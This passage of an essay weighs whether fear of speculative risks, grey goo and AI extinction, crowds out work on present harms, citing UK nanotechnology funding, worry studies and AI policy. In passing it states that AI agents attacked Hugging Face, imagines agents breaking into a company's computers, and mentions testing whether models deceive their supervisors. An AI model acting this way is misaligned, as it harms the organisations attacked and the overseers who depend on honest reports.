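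The government's reply in February 2005 promised "an immediate programme of research" but refused to fund the centre, and set up a committee to coordinate research instead. Soft Machines' *Nanotechnology uncertainties and (missed) opportunities*, a post on the physicist Richard Jones's blog, expressed doubt that this committee could make the research councils set money aside. The Royal Society welcomed much of the reply, but Times Higher Education's *UK pledges to review nanotechnology regulations* reported that the society was concerned about the lack of new funding. The society's president, Robert May, warned in BioEd Online's *Britain baulks at funding safety research* that Britain was in danger of squandering its lead. By 2006 the Royal Society and its partner academy thought Britain had lost that lead.

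The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the government, reviewed the government's progress the next year. The table uses figures from its report, *Nanosciences and Nanotechnologies* (2007).

| Purpose of British government spending | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Research on the toxicity, health and environmental effects of nanomaterials | £3 million over five years | £0.6 million |
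| Better ways to measure things at the nanoscale | £10 million over five years | £2 million |
| Bringing nanotechnology to market | £90 million over six years | £15 million |
| Research to advance nanotechnology | £40 million a year | £40 million |

The government spent about £90 on developing and selling nanotechnology for every £1 it spent on finding out whether nanomaterials were harmful. The academies had asked for £5 million to £6 million a year for safety research, about a tenth of the development money. They also knew of no agency that was funding work on self-replicating assemblers. Concern about grey goo therefore cannot have taken public money from toxicologists, who were competing instead with efforts to promote nanotechnology.

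Research on toxicity grew anyway. Seaton, another member of the working group, recalled in the Responsible Nano Forum collection that the government had provided almost no new money, yet "a substantial research effort" had begun. He thought the academies' report had helped persuade the European Union to pay for several programmes. He and other specialists in asbestos and air pollution also formed a research group without dedicated funding, and their Edinburgh partners later tested long nanotubes in mice. Government departments funded around £10 million of safety research between 2005 and 2008, less per year than the academies had wanted.

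The order of events suggests that the grey goo scare drew attention to toxicity. The scare worried the minister, he commissioned a study, and its report gave scientists a reason to investigate nanoparticles. Maynard, who was leading nanotechnology safety research at NIOSH in 2004, could not imagine as much activity on safety without the report. But researchers were already finding hints of toxicity before the report appeared, and environmental groups were campaigning about more than replicators, so Britain might have commissioned a similar study without the headlines. We can be fairly confident that the scare did not take money from toxicity research, but less confident that it helped.

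Jones thought the better-evidenced danger had displaced the more speculative ones, the opposite of what critics describe. He wrote in the same collection that toxicity dominated public discussion because research on it started late, and that the subject ended up "crowding out" the possible long-term consequences of nanotechnology. He attributed this partly to the government's slowness to fund research. A small early investment in toxicology might have left more room to discuss other concerns.

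### What headlines about extinction do to other worries

Hoes and Gilardi tested the displacement claim directly for AI in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the tone the same across groups, Hoes and Gilardi had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were and how much they would matter.

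In the first experiment, headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They also raised ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points, whereas distraction would have lowered them. In the third experiment, the increases were 0.25 and 0.12 points, but the 0.12 increase could easily be chance given the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if none of the effects were real, about three would pass a 5 per cent significance test by chance.

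One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after correction. In the third experiment, with 4,800 new participants, the rating was 0.11 points higher, too small a difference to distinguish from zero. The margin of error, calculated from the published figures, runs from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. A slight distraction is still possible, but a drop as large as 0.42 is unlikely.

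Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. So the public was not neglecting present harms to begin with, and reading five headlines did not change that.

These experiments measured opinions after a few minutes of reading, but people hear about AI over months or years. A participant can also rate two dangers highly at once, whereas newspaper space and parliamentary time are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the result as evidence that individuals are not simply distracted, and leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

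### Whether worry runs out

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed in the 1990s that people have a "finite pool of worry", so their concern about the environment falls when other worries grow. The 2008 recession seemed to support this, because people in Britain and the United States became less concerned about climate change as the economy got worse.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 British people in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four measures, respondents considered climate change as serious as before. On the fourth, the threat to themselves and their families, the average fell by 0.1 points on a five-point scale. Yet the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half once the pandemic began, from 0.145 to 0.064 per cent.

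Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found that as people in the United States, Italy and China paid more attention to Covid-19, they paid less to climate change but did not worry about it less. Attention therefore seems to be limited in a way that worry is not. The loss of attention may be temporary, since *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media* (2026) describes research in which attention to climate change later recovered towards its earlier level.

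Even a temporary loss of attention could do damage if a government sets its budget in the meantime. Psychologists quoted in CU Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) found that briefly directing people's attention to an environmental risk makes it seem more frightening and more worth reducing. People's support for spending may also change more easily than their level of worry. In an experiment by Genschel and colleagues, Europeans who read about Covid-19 or Russian aggression as well as climate change became less willing to support climate policies.

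People badly affected by a crisis can also worry more about other dangers. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, analysed a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from the autumn of 2023. Of those who said the war had completely changed their lives, 56 per cent were very or rather worried about extreme weather linked to climate change, compared with 44 per cent of those it had affected least. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, sex and region. But respondents answered the survey only once, and anxious people may report both a greater effect of the war and more worry about extreme weather.

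Even the COVID-19 pandemic barely reduced British concern about climate change, so stories about superintelligence are unlikely to make people stop worrying about lead. Obscure dangers such as carbon nanotubes might be easier to forget when other news arrives, because they have never been the permanent worry that Evensen and colleagues suggest climate change had become for many people.

In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) apply the idea of a finite pool of worry to AI. They compare superintelligence to the Siberian tiger, which attracts far more public concern than the endangered sandy blind mole-rat. They argue that Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films, has made superintelligence similarly charismatic, and that people may therefore worry too little about climate change.

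They usefully distinguish between worrying more because of new evidence and worrying more for other reasons, such as a frightening film. In early 2025 they accepted that ChatGPT justified a little more concern but attributed some of the increase to Skynet, the fictional AI in the Terminator films. Since then, OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face and AI has taken over a growing share of AI research, so evidence supports much more of today's concern.

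However, Agar and Vilaça do not estimate how much worry superintelligence deserves. Their argument also depends on extra worry about superintelligence reducing worry about climate change, which the pandemic studies give us reason to doubt. They also point out that a scientist working on a better cancer treatment can leave climate change to others. A society of specialists can address many dangers at once, even if each person has time for only one.

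### Laws, summits and grants

The case for displacement is more plausible in politics, where a few officials decide what gets done. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and found that hardly any considered the money, computer chips, ownership and politics on which AI depends. They argue that political attention is limited, so whatever one imagined future receives must come from another future or from a present problem. They give examples of the imagined future's influence:

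- In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction from AI in a speech to the European Parliament.
- A year later Yoshua Bengio, a leading computer scientist who has warned of that danger, became chair of a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.
- A Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required companies to test AI models for catastrophic risks and made them legally liable. The governor vetoed it in 2024.

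These examples show that people worried about extinction gained influence, but they don't show that anyone working on present harms lost it. To show a loss, Bareis and colleagues would need to compare how much time or money the same institutions gave to problems such as biased algorithms before and after the warnings.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Attention on existential risk from AI*, attempted such a comparison in late 2023. Its author, who works in AI governance and sides more with those who worry about extinction than with their critics, calls each piece of evidence weak. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued after months of publicity about extinction, still covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. The British government's AI Safety Summit gives the critics more support, because three of its four discussions of risk concerned catastrophic dangers. The organisers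 said that other international and national processes were better suited to addressing present harms.

Grants to organisations that work on present harms did not shrink. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the League $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Ford's grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute rose from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

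But this growth could have hidden displacement, because ChatGPT made people more interested in everything to do with AI. Without the talk of extinction, these organisations might have received even more. Foundations also take months to choose their grants, so the post could have detected only a sudden collapse.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT's success attracted investors and that the resulting boom made people more afraid of AI. This explanation is simpler than another version of the claim, in which talk of extinction makes AI look powerful, which attracts investment and distracts from present harms. The paper accepts that technology executives can distract from current harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves. Critics of those executives are then objecting to companies that want fewer rules, and people who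 fear extinction often object to them too.

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, ending both its provisions on discrimination and its reporting requirements for the most powerful models. Opponents of regulation had thus removed protection against both present harms and possible harms from more advanced AI.

### What moving the money would achieve

In 2023 the British government gave £100 million, then about $125 million, to a new taskforce on advanced AI, which became its AI Safety Institute. For comparison, donors pledged $11.34 billion in November 2025 for three years of work by the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. At that rate, £100 million would pay for about 12 days of the Global Fund's work.

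Closing the taskforce would therefore have made little difference to global health budgets, even if every pound had gone to them. But at $4,000 per life saved, $125 million spent on malaria medicine would save about 31,000 people, if malaria programmes could use that much more money equally well. Whoever controls the money still has to decide whether AI safety research would do more good.

A fair comparison excludes what companies spend on making AI more capable. Chips and data centres for a new model are not a response to the danger of superintelligence, just as the £90 million for commercialising nanotechnology was not a response to grey goo. People who fear superintelligence would often like companies to spend less on chips and data centres. Counting that money as safety spending would make concern about AI look far more expensive than it is.

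It is hard to say what spending on grey goo could be cut, because there is no budget for it. Newspapers could print fewer stories about replicators, and ethicists could write fewer papers about them, but that would free some attention and almost no money. Funders could also refuse future requests, such as Freitas's proposed worldwide watch by microscopic robots. That would be sensible, but nobody is about to fund such a system. Cancelling useful research on building with molecules would be a different decision, because that research has other benefits.

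### Measures that deal with both kinds of risk

Some precautions, such as a system for reporting accidents and warning signs, reduce the need to choose between risks. Britain set up a voluntary scheme in which companies could tell the government about the nanomaterials they made and any evidence of harm. The Council for Science and Technology called the scheme promising, but warned that it would fail if few companies took part or if they held back unfavourable results. The council recommended compulsory reporting as a last resort.

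A reporting system for AI could cover present and future dangers from the start. AI does something its developers did not intend both when a chatbot encourages a teenager to harm himself and when a group of agents breaks into another company's computers. One office could collect both kinds of report, protect the staff who made them and look for patterns. If reporting were voluntary, the companies with the most to hide would have the least reason to take part, which is the weakness the Council identified. Reports also come after the event, so they help with a catastrophe only if smaller failures come first.

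Independent testing can also address several risks at once. Outside experts with access to a model can check whether it discriminates against job applicants, gives dangerous medical advice or tries to deceive the people supervising it. Each test needs different skills, and a model that passes the first two could still fail the third. But all the testers need the same legal right to examine the model and the same protection from commercial pressure, which a government has to establish only once.

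Research on carbon nanotubes does little to prevent grey goo, but regular reviews can cover both risks. The British government had agreed to independent reviews after two and five years, which would also look for new developments in nanotechnology. The first review found no developments that raised new issues. If a laboratory had begun trying to build a free-living replicator, the reviewers could have noticed at little cost.

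The Council also suggested that government programmes supporting the nanotechnology industry consider reserving part of their budgets for research on toxicity and environmental effects. Governments that subsidise AI could do the same for safety research, covering both present harms and loss of control. The money would then come from budgets for developing the technology rather than from malaria programmes or work on lead.
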